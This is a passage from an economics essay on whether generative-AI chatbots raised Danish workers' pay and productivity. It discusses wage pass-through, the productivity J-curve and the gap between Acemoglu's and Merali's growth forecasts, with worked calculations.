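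About 35% of the new AI-related tasks consisted of overseeing AI, such as checking the quality of its output or whether its use followed the rules. Teachers, for example, reported having to spot AI-written homework. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of chatbots, mostly because their students used them. Surveys of hours saved that include only users miss these teachers.

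Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024 they were working more hours in their latest occupation than non-users were, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job. Earnings of the users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them into better-paid work, but people often change occupation for higher pay, so a comparison with everyone who was employed can't show how much of the 12 points is due to AI.

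### Why pay didn't change

The gains may have been too small to show up in payroll records. A 2.8% saving is modest, and workers may overestimate it. But that doesn't easily explain why pay rose no faster for people who said they saved more than an hour a day, about an eighth of a working day. Either they misjudged the saving badly, or the gain went somewhere other than their pay.

Employers may not pass the gains on to workers. A firm that buys a chatbot licence has little reason to share the benefit with its staff, and someone who uses a chatbot without telling the boss can't use it to ask for a raise. In Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), workers reported that only 3–7% of their time savings turned into higher pay. Other research cited in the paper also finds that only part of a productivity gain reaches wages. In Swedish data, workers received about 26% of gains specific to them and about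 10% of gains specific to their firm.

This makes payroll data a weak test of productivity. If pay rose by no more than 2%, the largest gain in productivity that could have produced such a rise depends on the share that reaches pay:

| Share of a productivity gain that reaches pay | Largest gain consistent with a 2% limit on pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 26% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |

The Danish records rule out a large pay rise for chatbot users, but they are much weaker evidence of how much users' output rose. If a tenth of the gain reached pay, chatbots could have raised output by 15%, as the assistant did for the customer-support agents, and the records would look the same.

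Workers may also spend the time they save on leisure at work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) divides time at work into active work and leisure, and argues that people cut their active hours when their employer expects a fixed amount of output. Payroll records can't show this, because someone who finishes at three and reads the news until five is still recorded as working a full day. The Danish survey gives the idea less support, since few respondents said they took more breaks, though they might be reluctant to admit it.

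How long workers keep the gain depends on what employers expect. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said their employer had expected more of them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. If employers simply raise their targets, faster work leads to more output rather than higher pay or shorter hours.

The data may also end too early to show the benefits. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt a major technology first spend time on training and reorganising, and the benefits appear in the statistics only later. The new Danish tasks fit this description, because about a quarter of them involved fitting chatbots into existing work. But people who had started using chatbots by late 2023 had seen no change in pay either, and there was no sign of a growing effect. The records also stop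 before coding agents came into wide use in 2025, so they don't cover the effects of those agents.

Comparing users with non-users can't detect a change that affects both. If AI had lowered the pay of every accountant in Denmark equally, the estimate would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of this and found none. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of the country's hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots hadn't affected their pay.

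These explanations can all be partly true. Someone might save less time than they think, use half of it to do more work and take the rest as a break. I give the most weight to weak pass-through, because it is well documented for other productivity gains and would hide even a large effect of AI.

### Growth forecasts from task experiments

Economists use a similar multiplication to get from experiments to the whole economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) forecast that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used), or about 0.7% over ten years. Merali used the same framework and got about 20%.

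The calculation is

gain = share of tasks AI can help with × share of those where using it pays × saving on each task × labour's share of costs

Both forecasts assume that AI can help with 19.9% of tasks and that labour makes up 57% of their cost. Acemoglu put the saving in labour costs at 27%, an average from early studies of writing and customer support, including Noy and Zhang's. Multiplying these three numbers gives a gain of 3.1%, so his total of 0.7% implies that using AI is profitable in only about 23% of those tasks.

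Merali assumed that using AI pays in all of them, since running a model costs very little next to a professional's wages. He replaced the 27% with the 81% rise in earnings per minute from his own experiment. He then assumed that new models would cut the time per task by another 8% a year, and took the fifth year as typical of the decade:

1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 175%

Changing one assumption at a time shows how far each one moves the forecast:

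| Assumptions | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.7% |
| Using AI pays in every task it can help with | 3.1% |
| ...and the gain per task is 81% | 9.2% |
| ...and models keep improving by 8% a year | 19.9% |

Whether using AI pays changes the forecast most, by more than a factor of four. The higher starting gain triples it, and the yearly improvement in models roughly doubles it again. Most of the disagreement about the next ten years comes from how widely firms will find AI worth using and how much it will save them when they do, though we can't tell from this who is right.

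Merali's 175% has to be converted before it can go into the formula, though, because the formula uses a cost saving, like Acemoglu's 27%, and no cost can fall by more than 100%. People who produce 2.75 times as much per hour spend 64% less time on each piece of work, so 64% is the figure to use. It gives a cost saving of about 7%, which would let the economy produce about 8% more with the same resources.

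The labour in tasks that AI can help with makes up about 11% of the economy's costs (0.199 × 0.57). Even if AI did all of that work instantly and for free, the same resources would produce only about 13% more. A 20% gain would require people to shift towards the things that AI makes cheaper, but Merali's calculation keeps the mix of tasks fixed.

The 81% also depends on how Merali averaged earnings per minute. If he had started from the 7% rise in output per hour that his average times imply, and kept the rest of his method, he would have forecast about 7% instead of 20%.

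If American workers really save 2.2% of their hours and use the time to produce equally valuable work, total factor productivity has already risen by about 2.2% × 0.57 ≈ 1.3%, nearly twice what Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. So either workers overstate the hours they save, much of the saved time produces nothing that the statistics count, or his forecast is too low.
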